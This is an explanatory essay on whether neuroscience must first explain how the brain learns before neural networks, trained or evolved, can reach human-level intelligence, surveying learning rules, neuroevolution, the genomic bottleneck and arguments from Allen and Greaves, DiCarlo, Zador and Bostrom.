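# Whether neuroscience must explain how the brain learns before neural networks can evolve human-level intelligence

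## How neural networks learn, how they can be evolved, and what is in dispute

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, and the network learns by changing those strengths in response to experience rather than having its behaviour programmed by hand. Brains also seem to learn largely by changing the connections between their cells, but neuroscientists understand only part of how they do it. Some forecasters conclude that neural networks cannot produce human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, until neuroscientists have explained the brain's learning procedure. Others think a rough outline of that procedure is enough, or that engineers can find a different one, if necessary by imitating evolution, which means repeatedly changing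 networks at random and keeping the better ones.

### Neurons, synapses and weights

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a signal of its own when they add up to enough. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the number of neurons in the human brain between 61 and 99 billion; the familiar figure of 86 billion is based on four brains. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. When the sending neuron fires, it releases chemicals into a narrow gap, and the receiving neuron responds to them. *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* puts the number of synapses in the hundreds of trillions. Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with use. Lasting changes of this sort are called synaptic plasticity, which most neuroscientists think underlies learning.

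An artificial network keeps very little of the brain's biological detail. Each connection has a weight, a number that corresponds to the strength of a synapse. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. In a network that labels photographs, the pixels enter at one end and a label comes out at the other, usually after several layers of units. If every unit connects to every other, a network of N units has about N² weights. A large network therefore has far more weights than units, and nearly all its information is stored in them. A learning rule is the procedure that determines how each weight, or each synapse in a brain, changes with experience.

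### Three ways to change a weight

The smallest possible network has one input x, one weight w and one output y = wx. In this example, the input is 1 and the weight is 0.5, so the output is 0.5, but the right answer (the target, t) is 0. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step and is 0.1 here.

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two cells grows stronger when the first "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" the second (quoted in Sharp 2024, *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*). The simplest formula for this is Δw = ηxy, where Δw is the change in the weight. In the example it gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the weight rises to 0.55. This is the wrong direction, because the formula does not include the target. Each repetition multiplies the weight by 1.1, without limit, so researchers who use Hebb's rule usually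 add a term that holds the weights down. The rule is good at recording which things occur together. In Sharp's illustration, a woman meets a tall man in a blue cap and can later recall his name from his height and cap. The rule also needs only information present at the synapse, which makes it attractive as a biological explanation.

Gradient descent starts from a measure of error, such as E = ½(y − t)². The gradient, ∂E/∂w, is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. The rule Δw = −η∂E/∂w therefore moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Here ∂E/∂w = (y − t)x = 0.5 and the step is −0.05, so the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Further steps move it towards 0, where the output is correct.

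With one weight, the gradient is easy to calculate. In a deep network, which has several layers, it is harder to see how a weight near the input affects the error at the output, and backpropagation is the standard way to work this out. Suppose the signal passes through two weights in a row, so that h = w₁x and y = w₂h. The gradient for w₂ is (y − t)h. The gradient for w₁ is (y − t)w₂x, in which the output error is carried back through w₂. Repeating this step from layer to layer gives the gradient for every weight in a single backward pass. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that units in the middle layers come to represent useful features that nobody specified. *EA4LLM* (2025), which proposes an alternative, puts the computation needed for training at two to three times that of just running the network, plus a good deal of extra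 memory. Nearly all large networks learn this way, although *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues) notes that researchers have historically found the method biologically problematic.

Another method needs no formula for the direction. It changes the weight by a random amount, runs the network again, and keeps the change if the score improves. A change of −0.03 gives a weight of 0.47 and lowers the error from 0.125 to about 0.110, so the method keeps it. It would reject a change of +0.03, which raises the error to about 0.140.

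| Method | Rule | What the change depends on | New weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule | Δw = ηxy | Activity on both sides of the connection | 0.55 |
| Gradient descent | Δw = −η∂E/∂w | The effect of this weight on the error | 0.45 |
| Random change | Add a random number; keep it if the score improves | The score of the whole network | 0.47 after a draw of −0.03; still 0.5 after +0.03 |

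These methods differ much more in a network with a billion weights. If all the weights change at random and the score goes up, it is almost impossible to tell from the score alone which changes helped. Working out which connections deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment. Backpropagation solves this problem by calculation, for every weight at once. Hebb's rule does not address it, so researchers often multiply Hebb's formula by a reward signal r, which gives Δw = ηxyr. If a wrong answer makes r equal to −1, the step in the example becomes −0.05 and the weight drops to 0.45, just as with gradient descent. But every connection in a large network would receive the same r, however much it contributed to the mistake.

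### Evolving a network

Evolutionary search applies random changes to a whole population, and neuroevolution is evolutionary search applied to neural networks. A simple version starts with 100 networks with random weights, scores each one on a task, keeps the best 20, and replaces the other 80 with altered and recombined copies of those 20. A network's score is called its fitness. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), for example, fitness is the total reward a network collects during one run of a task.

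How well evolution works depends heavily on what the programmer rewards. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they selected robots for getting close to the exit, the robots kept running into dead ends near it, and one got out in 3 of 40 runs. When they ignored the exit and selected for behaviour unlike that of other robots, one got out in 39 runs.

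Evolutionary search can also use the information in the failures. Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, start from one set of weights, try many small random perturbations, and move the weights by the average of all the perturbations, each multiplied by the fitness it produced. In the one-weight example, suppose the two perturbations are +0.03 and −0.03, as above, and fitness is the error with a minus sign. The difference in fitness is −0.03 over a distance of 0.06, so the slope is −0.5. This gives the direction and size of the gradient step from two trial runs, without calculus.

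In a large network the estimate is much noisier and needs many more trials. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch using populations of up to 1,048,576, compared with at most 1,440 in a well-known 2017 study. Their model reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a comparison model trained by backpropagation (lower is better). The two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better, but the result does show that a language model can learn something without backpropagation. "Trial and error" can mean anything from pure guessing to something close to gradient descent, so anyone who argues that it is hopeless has to specify which kind they mean.

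### Two levels of search

Unlike natural evolution, the search described so far changes the weights directly. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes evolution as an outer loop that changes genomes over generations, and learning as an inner loop that changes synapses within one lifetime.

The outer loop cannot write the inner loop's results into the genome because they would not fit. Zador considers a brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10³ synapses per neuron. Specifying the target of one synapse takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds about one gigabyte, which is too small by a factor of roughly a million. Evolution must therefore have selected rules for wiring up a brain as it grows and for changing its synapses afterwards. Zador thinks that most of what animals can do comes from the initial wiring. A colt, for example,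 walks within hours of birth, which is too soon for it to have learned from nothing with any learning rule.

A small genome can encode a lot of ability. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small network as the genome, to generate the weights of a network 322 times its size. Before any training of its own, the larger network recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% after full training. On a harder task with colour photographs, the inherited weights gave the network a head start, but it learned no faster from there. For efficiency, Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both the evolutionary loop and the learning loop, so their result shows that such compact genomes exist, but not how long random variation would take to find one.

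Programmers can also evolve the learning rule itself. The textbook chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* describes a 2008 experiment by Soltoggio and colleagues that used an extended form of Hebb's rule. The change in a weight was proportional to Axy + Bx + Cy + D, where x and y are the activities of the two connected neurons, and a separate "modulatory" neuron could amplify or reverse the change. Evolution set the constants A, B, C and D, the learning rate, the starting weights and the number of neurons. Each network then had 100 trials in a T-shaped maze, and at some point the experimenters moved the larger reward to the other arm. Networks that could change their own weights did significantly better than those with fixed weights, though some fixed-weight networks also solved the task. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*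 (2026) instead keeps standard learning rules from biology, multiplies them by reward, and evolves the wiring.

Both experiments used some neuroscience, since people supplied a Hebbian form for the learning rule and evolution determined the rest. It is harder to say whether a search could succeed without even that hint, and that question is much closer to what the forecasters disagree about.

The two levels also make comparisons between machines and people confusing. AI researchers use "learning" for any process that sets a network's weights, while neuroscientists reserve it for changes within a lifetime. A network that starts from random weights has to acquire through training both what a child inherits and what a child learns. Zador suggests, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning".

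### What is in dispute

"AI needs neuroscience" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The claim can mean that nobody will build human-level AI of any kind until neuroscience has explained how brains learn. Zador comes close to this view when he writes that human abilities are so specialised that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve" them. Even if he is right, it doesn't quite follow that anyone has to study brains. Biological evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of synapses, and an artificial search might in principle arrive at a brain-like machine in the same way. The conclusion that neuroscience must come first also requires the premise that such a search would take too much computation.

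A weaker claim is that neuroscience is necessary for AI that imitates the brain. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, wrote that further advances in neuroscience were probably needed for a "radically bottom-up approach", in which a machine learns from experience as a child does. Some version of this claim is true almost by definition, since it is hard to copy the brain without knowing how it works. It is still unclear how much one has to know, and whether imitating the brain is the fastest way to reach human-level AI. A single human-level system built without the neuroscience would refute the claim about all AI, but not this weaker one.

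The mildest version of the claim is that neuroscience would speed up AI progress. Gardner, in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, suggests that discovering how biological circuits adjust their synapses might improve artificial networks. In his opening pages, Zador also says only that principles from neuroscience "might accelerate" progress. No single machine could refute this claim. Testing it would require comparing how fast AI advances with and without ideas from neuroscience.

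All three claims concern neuroscience still to come. Nobody disputes that the first neural networks took their units and connections from the brain.

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends on which of these claims is right. If all human-level AI must wait for an account of how synapses learn, it cannot arrive before that account, and faster computers will not bring it forward. If only imitation of the brain must wait, the date for that route depends on neuroscience, but another route may be quicker. If neuroscience merely helps, its progress is one of several influences on the date, alongside computing power, data and engineering.

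People disagree about how much neuroscience is needed to evolve neural networks with human-level intelligence. Some think researchers must first understand how the brain learns, because trial and error without that knowledge is hopeless. Others think a few principles of brain learning are enough and researchers can ignore the remaining detail. A third group thinks no neuroscience is needed, because engineering or automated search can find learning rules that work whether or not the brain uses them.

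## The case that the brain's learning mechanisms must be understood first

The argument for putting neuroscience first begins with the observation that brains already do what AI researchers would like machines to do. In its strict form it has four premises:

1. The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence.
2. Its intelligence comes from the way it learns, and neuroscientists do not yet know in detail how it learns.
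3. There are so many possible learning systems, and so few that work, that trial and error will not find a working one in any reasonable time.
4. Only knowledge of the brain can narrow the choice enough to make the search practical.

If all four are true, nobody will build a neural network with human-level intelligence until neuroscientists have explained how the brain learns. Few authors defend the whole argument. Most who want AI to follow the brain claim only that neuroscience is useful, including some who at first seem to claim more.

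### What each premise requires

The brain's existence shows that at least one design works, but not that other designs fail or are even rare. The premise that the brain is the only example also depends on what counts as general intelligence. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) distinguish "simulated" general intelligence, which they think language models may already show, from "actual" general intelligence, for which they think a body may be key. If general intelligence is judged by performance, the brain may already not be the only example. If only the "actual" kind counts, the premise is safer, but the conclusion no longer covers every machine that matches people at intellectual tasks.

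Hardly anyone doubts that neuroscientists have a lot left to discover about how the brain learns, but this gap in knowledge holds AI back only if learning is the source of the brain's power and engineers need the missing details. If Zador was right in 2019 that most animal ability comes from inherited wiring, the first thing to explain is how brains grow. Engineers may also not need many of the details, since much of a synapse's chemistry may serve to keep the cell alive rather than to make learning work.

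The premise about trial and error requires that working designs be rare and that nearly right designs perform no better than hopeless ones, or so little better that a search can't follow the improvement. Suppose a learning system involves 100 yes-or-no design choices and exactly one combination works. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and blind guessing would have to go through half of them on average. But if every correct choice improves the score a little, a search can start anywhere, flip one choice at a time, keep the flips that help, and finish in about 100 trials.

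In the same example, a neuroscientist who could settle 70 of the 100 choices would leave 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, which is manageable if each trial takes little computation. According to the argument, neuroscience is needed to narrow the search in this way. But mathematics and experience with earlier networks might settle some of the choices too, and the argument works only if they don't settle enough. Neuroscientists also have to work out which details of the brain's circuits, biophysics and chemistry are important for AI and which engineers can ignore. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, count this as part of the greatest challenge for their own programme. One way to find out whether a detail matters is to build networks with and without it. In that case the two fields would have to advance together, and neuroscience would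 not really come first.

### Allen and Greaves and the complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves came closer to the strict argument than most. Their 2011 MIT Technology Review article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", challenged the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on the growth of computing power in predicting that machines would far outstrip human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves objected that running existing software faster isn't enough, and that creating sufficiently advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

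AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a reconstruction of Allen and Greaves's article, lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think all three will take too long to meet Kurzweil's schedule.

They expect understanding to come slowly because neuroscience has barely begun to explain cognition and its discoveries arrive irregularly. One of their examples is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense activity, which is just the kind of discovery the strict argument calls for. They also describe a "complexity brake". As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they "require more and more specialized knowledge" to describe it and have to keep expanding their theories, according to extracts in *Existential risk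 from AI*. In another extract, in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they apply this to the brain, arguing that the closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find and the harder the brain's structure becomes to understand.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that duplicating a brain could avoid the problem, because scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's answer, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, was that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how everything functions together.

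The answer is only partly convincing. A scan might show where every synapse is, but the copied brain could not learn as the original did unless its programmers also knew how synapses change. They might not need to know how the whole brain produces thought, just as someone could simulate a bird part by part and watch it fly without a theory of flight. The case for neuroscience first is strongest for this kind of copying, because it requires knowing how the brain's parts work.

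Allen and Greaves judged that AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch, was not speeding up exponentially, and was subject to the same complexity brake.

AI Impacts regards the claims about speed as the controversial part of the argument. Allen and Greaves describe progress as slow but do not measure it, so it is hard to tell whether it will fall short by a particular date. People with at least as much expertise also disagree with them. Even if each deeper level of the brain is harder to explain, as the complexity brake implies, an engineer may not have to go very deep. Kurzweil made a related argument in his reply, that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome. And if brains do get harder to understand as people learn more about them, that is a reason to put more effort into building AI from scratch, unless the same effect slows AI research just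 as much.

Allen and Greaves say that an understanding of human cognition is necessary, but some of that could come from psychology, and they don't single out synapses. AI Impacts also reads them as treating construction from scratch as a separate route that is possible but a long way off, which is hard to reconcile with the word "requires".

### DiCarlo's needle in a haystack

MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo argues against unguided trial and error in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, an MIT School of Science essay that first appeared in Wired in February 2018. He compares intelligence to a skyscraper whose floors are layers of algorithms. People are aware of some of the upper floors, such as logical reasoning, and these inspired the first AI researchers. The foundations are abilities that people rarely notice, such as recognising an acquaintance or following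 one voice at a crowded party. Many algorithms might explain any one layer, so engineers would struggle to find the right one without measurements of the brain to guide them.

His evidence comes from vision. For decades, engineers wrote vision programs that fell far short of human sight, while neuroscientists collected measurements without discovering the brain's algorithm. In his account, the breakthrough came when researchers built many-layered networks whose units responded to images much as neurons do, and trained them on tasks that people are good at. In 2012, once hardware was fast enough to train them on millions of images, these networks rivalled human vision in several areas.

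This supports only part of the strict argument. Studies of the visual system suggested how to arrange the layers, but backpropagation set the weights, and nobody first had to discover how synapses in the visual cortex change. The haystack comparison also conflates two searches. If many algorithms might explain human vision, it is hard to find the one the brain uses. But an engineer who just wants a machine that can see can use any algorithm that works, so that search is easier if several do.

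DiCarlo's conclusion is milder than his metaphor. He leaves open whether reverse engineering the brain will continue to provide "a faster and safer route to real AI" than engineering that ignores it. That makes neuroscience useful, possibly very useful, but not necessary.

### The NeuroAI programme

DiCarlo also co-wrote the 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues, whose 27 authors include the deep-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They call for a large research programme in NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience and AI overlap, and propose starting with animals. They argue that abstract thought evolved recently and rests on much older abilities to perceive and move. If AI could match those abilities in a mouse, the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller.

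"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes an "embodied Turing test" as the goal. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The embodied version compares how artificial and real animals deal with the physical world, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates, mostly in simulation, using what neuroscientists know about each animal's neural circuits.

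Zador and colleagues also expect the programme to "greatly accelerate" the search for general-purpose circuits by borrowing from those that evolution has optimised for life in the real world over hundreds of millions of years. Even if they are right, the search might still succeed without this borrowing, though more slowly.

The paper discusses the brain's learning mechanisms mainly in connection with recurrent networks, in which signals loop back so that the output depends on earlier events. Credit assignment, or working out what contributed to a result, has to cover earlier moments as well as connections in such a network. The paper argues that engineers in 2022 had no efficient way to do this and instead used very large networks without loops, while brains apparently do it very efficiently. This is one of several possible reasons why a brain runs on about 20 watts. Training the language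 model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for over 5,000 years. The comparison is a good reason to study how brains assign credit, but it would show that AI has to copy them only if energy or computing power ran out before less efficient methods reached human-level intelligence.

Critics of the programme object that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aircraft designers aren't trying to match everything a bird can do. Designers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds closely. This is a fair answer for robots, but it carries less weight for purely intellectual work, where a machine might outperform people without matching everything they can do.

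Overall, the paper claims that NeuroAI would accelerate progress and that new inspiration from natural intelligence is "quite likely" needed. A newsletter article written in response, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, concedes that none of the paper's arguments shows that neuroscience is necessary, and adds one meant to be stronger. It argues that engineers could abandon flapping wings because they had aerodynamics, a theory that covers both birds and planes. There is no such theory of intelligence, it says, so trying to reach human-level AI by trial and error, or by adding data and computing power, is "a fool's errand".

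Even this article says that engineers could in theory have built planes without the science of aerodynamics. That science drew on Newtonian physics and fluid dynamics as well as the study of birds. If AI does need a general theory of intelligence, that theory could likewise draw on mathematics or experiments on artificial networks in addition to neuroscience.

### Statements from 2026

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, published by Fellous and colleagues in January 2026, came out of a workshop of neuroscientists, engineers and AI researchers. By then it was harder to argue from the failures of language models, which the paper credits with human or superhuman performance on a range of language tasks. Fellous and colleagues say that NeuroAI "has the potential" to improve the scope and efficiency of AI, which is a claim that it could be useful rather than that it is necessary. They also list a shortage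 of visible success stories among the field's weaknesses.

Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks it is naive to expect the specialised brain areas that evolution produced to emerge from correlations among words. He says a real AI must have a model of the world that includes objects, time, space and causality, and to match human reasoning it must also represent symbols and understand other minds. Neurobiologists are "still clueless" about how the human brain does this, he writes, and a machine can't learn to do it by experiencing every possible arrangement of symbols, because there are too many.

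This sounds like the strict argument, but Stryker recommends robotics, because a robot has to cope with real objects and real physics. He doesn't ask engineers to wait for neurobiologists to find the answer. Not everyone accepts his claim that language models have no model of the world, and according to the report's introduction, they seem to have one.

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, supplies the premise about rarity when he writes that the architectures of successful complex systems are "rare in configuration space and hard to find". Yet he calls the usual approach, which starts with a generic network and relies on training, effective but costly in data and computation. He worries more that it will produce alien minds with hidden flaws, and he thinks that researchers must turn to biology and psychology if they want agents that think as people do. Other participants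 vary in how much they claim:

| Participant | What current AI lacks | What the participant claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Zador | Energy efficiency, autonomy, learning from a few examples | Meeting these challenges will require research into how animals do it |
| Blake Richards | Energy efficiency, autonomy, networks that people can interpret | Neuroscience is useful, since brains and AI face shared problems such as credit assignment |
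| Yulia Sandamirskaya | Learning, abstraction and reasoning of the human kind | AI needs a pipeline from neuroscience and cognitive science to get beyond the status quo |
| Terrence Sejnowski | A body, and thinking that outlasts a conversation | Fast weight changes like those in brains might help |
| Bing Brunton | A body | Embodied NeuroAI may be a necessary path to intelligence |
| Tobi Delbruck | The skill to do household and farm work | Some brain-like computing principles are useful, but "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" |

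Brunton reasons that intelligence requires a body because the only systems people agree are intelligent have one. But those systems are also all made of living cells, so the same reasoning would imply that intelligence requires cells too. Known examples alone can't establish which of their shared features matter.

Sejnowski comes closest to naming a missing piece of synaptic plasticity. People can hold on to a train of thought for hours, and nobody knows the neural mechanism. He suggests that this ability may depend on rapid, temporary changes in the strength of connections, and that a language model with similar changes and a body might begin to think as people do. Engineers could test that idea before neuroscientists confirm it. The workshop's group on learning is also open to experiment, and proposes using "something akin to evolution" to search for compact sets of rules from which networks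 could grow. So these researchers don't dismiss trial and error, but they want biology to suggest what to search through.

Some authors have built on what neuroscientists already know. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, calls neuroscience "data-rich but theory-poor" and complains that very little is known about the brain's algorithms. He therefore starts from two principles he considers secure: the brain represents information by the joint activity of many neurons, and it retrieves memories by their content rather than by an address. He derives from these a memory in which each item is a small set of active neurons out of a thousand or more. The network learns by switching individual connections on, forgets when they disconnect, and can recover a whole item from part of it. The core algorithm takes about 50 lines of code and uses neither backpropagation nor finely graded weights.

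Overmann accepts that future AI may diverge from biology, and describes biological plausibility as an engineering strategy for getting past the limits of deep learning. He works from two broad principles and fills in the rest himself, so if a design like his reached general intelligence, that would count against the premise that the details of brain learning must be understood first. So far he offers small models of basic cognitive functions, and even simple language remains a goal.

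## The case that a few principles of brain learning are enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case for a few broad principles before Overmann did. He argued in 1998 that engineers could reach human-level AI, and soon go beyond it, by giving a machine the brain's basic learning methods and letting it learn much as a child does. This would require finding out what those methods are, but not explaining the whole brain or modeling it "in any biologically realistic way".

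### Bostrom's three requirements

Bostrom's plan needs fast enough hardware, suitable learning rules, an adequate starting architecture and plenty of sensory input. He thought 1998 technology could already provide the input. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors would supply a steady stream of information, and robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine act on the world and observe the results.

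He considered Hebb's rule more realistic than backpropagation, which he expected to scale badly, but nobody had explained how Hebb's rule alone could produce everything people learn. It would need to be combined with at least some form of learning from reward, and perhaps with undiscovered rules. Even so, he found it plausible that the brain uses "maybe as few as two or three" learning rules and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them.

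Bostrom gives no evidence for this small number, and experimenters have measured many forms of plasticity at real synapses. Even someone who knew that the brain had only three rules might not know them precisely enough to build anything. Hebb's rule and its reward-based version differ by a single symbol, yet they change the weight in the earlier example in opposite directions.

Bostrom thought the starting architecture was the more serious problem. A newborn's brain already has a structure, but neuroscientists didn't know exactly what it was or how much of it a machine would need. His plan would be hard to carry out if every mental ability depended on its own "hopelessly complicated" inborn circuit, because engineers would then have to copy the circuits one by one. He spends most of his argument trying to show that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of our complex thinking,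 isn't built that way.

### Rewired ferrets and Braille readers

Bostrom's main evidence is that one part of the cortex can sometimes do another part's job. If a child loses a large piece of cortex early enough, other areas often take over its functions. In the best-known experiments, researchers redirected signals from the eyes to a part of the brain that normally processes sound.

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers operated on newborn hamsters and ferrets. They damaged a midbrain area that normally receives signals from the eyes, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay station, so the auditory cortex received visual input as it developed.

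*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes how cells in the ferrets' auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles and formed patches like those in a normal visual cortex. It also describes a later experiment in which researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to light and sound. The ferrets could still do this after losing the usual visual pathway on that side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals became much worse at detecting light but could still detect sound.

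Bostrom also cites a 1997 experiment in which people who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. If visual cortex can process touch and auditory cortex can process sight, each area's speciality must come partly from the signals it receives. Engineers might then need only one general learning circuit instead of a separate design for every sense and skill.

Makin and Krakauer think researchers have misread this kind of evidence. They say researchers who claim that a brain area has changed its function must show that it performs a new computation and that the animal uses the result. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't depend on cells tuned to angles. An area that can detect a sound may be able to detect any signal that reaches it.

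Brain injury usually seems to strengthen abilities that were already present. In mice, each whisker has its own patch of cortex. When a stroke destroyed one patch, cells in the neighbouring patches did not switch to that patch's whisker. Some had already responded to it before the stroke, and these became more responsive when researchers plucked the other whiskers and forced the mouse to rely on it.

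The Braille evidence has a similar alternative explanation. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* reports that in infants, as in blind adults, the visual cortex has stronger links with the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control, than with areas for movement and the other senses. Blind adults' visual cortex may therefore build on connections that every baby has. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* contrasts the older idea that young cortex can take on a wide range of functions with a newer account that places more emphasis on these long-range connections, which limit the information an area can receive.

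These criticisms weaken the claim that any piece of cortex can learn to do anything, but they do less damage to the idea that different areas work in the same way. The ferret researchers, whom Makin and Krakauer quote, suggested that the main sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality", meaning whichever sense the input comes from. An engineer who copied those operations once could use them for sight, sound and touch, but would also have to know which areas to connect to which. This makes the starting architecture a bigger part of the job than Bostrom hoped. Still, someone could know how the brain is wired without knowing how synapses change.

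### The whale and dolphin objection

Bostrom also points out that the cortex looks much alike from one region to another, especially in infants, and even from one species to another, with the same layers and similar cells and connections. *Metaplasticity framework for cross-modal synaptic plasticity in adults* mentions exceptions, such as the whisker patches of rodents and, in some carnivores and primates, columns of visual cortex that each respond mainly to one eye. Still, the general similarity is what one would expect if a single mechanism did most of the cortex's learning.

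If so, it is puzzling that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than people but no human-level language or abstract thought. Bostrom raises this objection himself and describes an experiment with two dolphins in a pool divided by a net. One dolphin worked out how to operate a device that released fish on both sides. The experimenters then moved that dolphin to the other side and put the second next to the device. The second took just as long to learn how to operate it, although the first would have gained by telling it what to do.

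Bostrom replies that the difference between people and dolphins could be very simple. People might have an inborn "drive" to learn about abstract relationships, which dolphins lack because such knowledge is of little use to them at sea. He thinks it more likely that the human cortex has some structural features that other animals lack, but he says these too could come from small changes to "a few basic parameters". Humans outstripped other apes quickly by evolutionary standards, so evolution cannot have added much detailed content.

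The evolution from apes to people took a short time, which limits how many changes to the brain there can have been. A simple explanation is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that it is correct or make the changes easy to identify. The argument also covers only this last step. Ape brains evolved over a much longer period and may contain plenty of elaborate structure that a machine would need as well.

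Bostrom concludes that the amount of neuroscience needed for this approach "may be very limited". In 1998, he thought further advances were probably needed even to build a machine as intelligent as one of the higher animals, and his "wild guess" was that they would take about fifteen years. He agrees with Allen and Greaves that anyone who imitates the brain has to wait for neuroscience, but he expects a much shorter wait.

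### How much design fits in the genome

The size of the genome is another reason to think that the brain's basic design is fairly simple. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If the genome described only synapses, it would have one bit for every 17,000 of them. Zador estimates that describing each synapse would take about 37 bits.

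Kurzweil gets a much smaller figure by removing repetition, since one sequence alone occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* (2001), he counted 23 million bytes of useful information, which he said was less than Microsoft Word. He gave a range of 30 to 100 million bytes in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006).

| Estimate | Information in the genome | Synapses for every bit |
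|---|---|---|
| All base pairs, uncompressed | 750 million bytes | About 17,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | 30 to 100 million bytes | About 125,000 to 420,000 |
| Edge essay, 2001 | 23 million bytes | About 540,000 |

*Kurzweil responds* (2011) uses the genome argument against Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. If the brain's design fits in the genome, much of the complexity neuroscientists find must come from repeated patterns, chance and experience, and engineers would not have to reproduce it piece by piece.

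The argument rules out a design that specifies every connection, but it is much weaker evidence for a design with only two or three principles. At 50 characters a line, 23 million bytes is a program of 460,000 lines, which has room for thousands of special-purpose circuits as well as a few general learning rules. A short description can also be hard to discover, just as a 16-character password can be hard to guess. And the genome leaves a lot to physics and chemistry. For example, a gene specifies the sequence of a protein but not how the protein folds or what it does in a cell, and a programmer might have to work some of that out.

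Kurzweil also thought a few principles would not be enough. In the 2001 essay, he expected engineers to reverse-engineer "hundreds of regions, each with different methods". He also denied that they could simply set up a huge evolutionary algorithm and wait for human-level intelligence to emerge.

Zador starts from nearly the same numbers but reaches the opposite conclusion about what is innate. He calls the mismatch between genome and brain a "genomic bottleneck", and thinks that hundreds of millions of years of selection have encoded much innate ability in wiring rules compact enough for the genome to hold. For instance, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by mothers of another species still grow up to dig the kind their biological parents dig.

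Zador also explains why evolution would favour inborn skill. In his example, one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another performs at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If the two are otherwise equal, more of the first species will survive that month, and they will reproduce sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it eventually leads to better performance, for example because the surroundings change faster than instincts can evolve.

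Both sides can accept the arithmetic because it limits only how much information the genome holds. The same number of bytes could describe a general-purpose learner or a large collection of instincts. Besides their digit-reading network, Shuvaev and colleagues compressed one that plays the video game *BeamRider* from 3.3 million weights to fewer than 1,000 numbers, a factor of about 3,500. The network rebuilt from those numbers played very well from its first game. A small genome therefore doesn't prove that little is innate, although the human brain would need far more compression than this.

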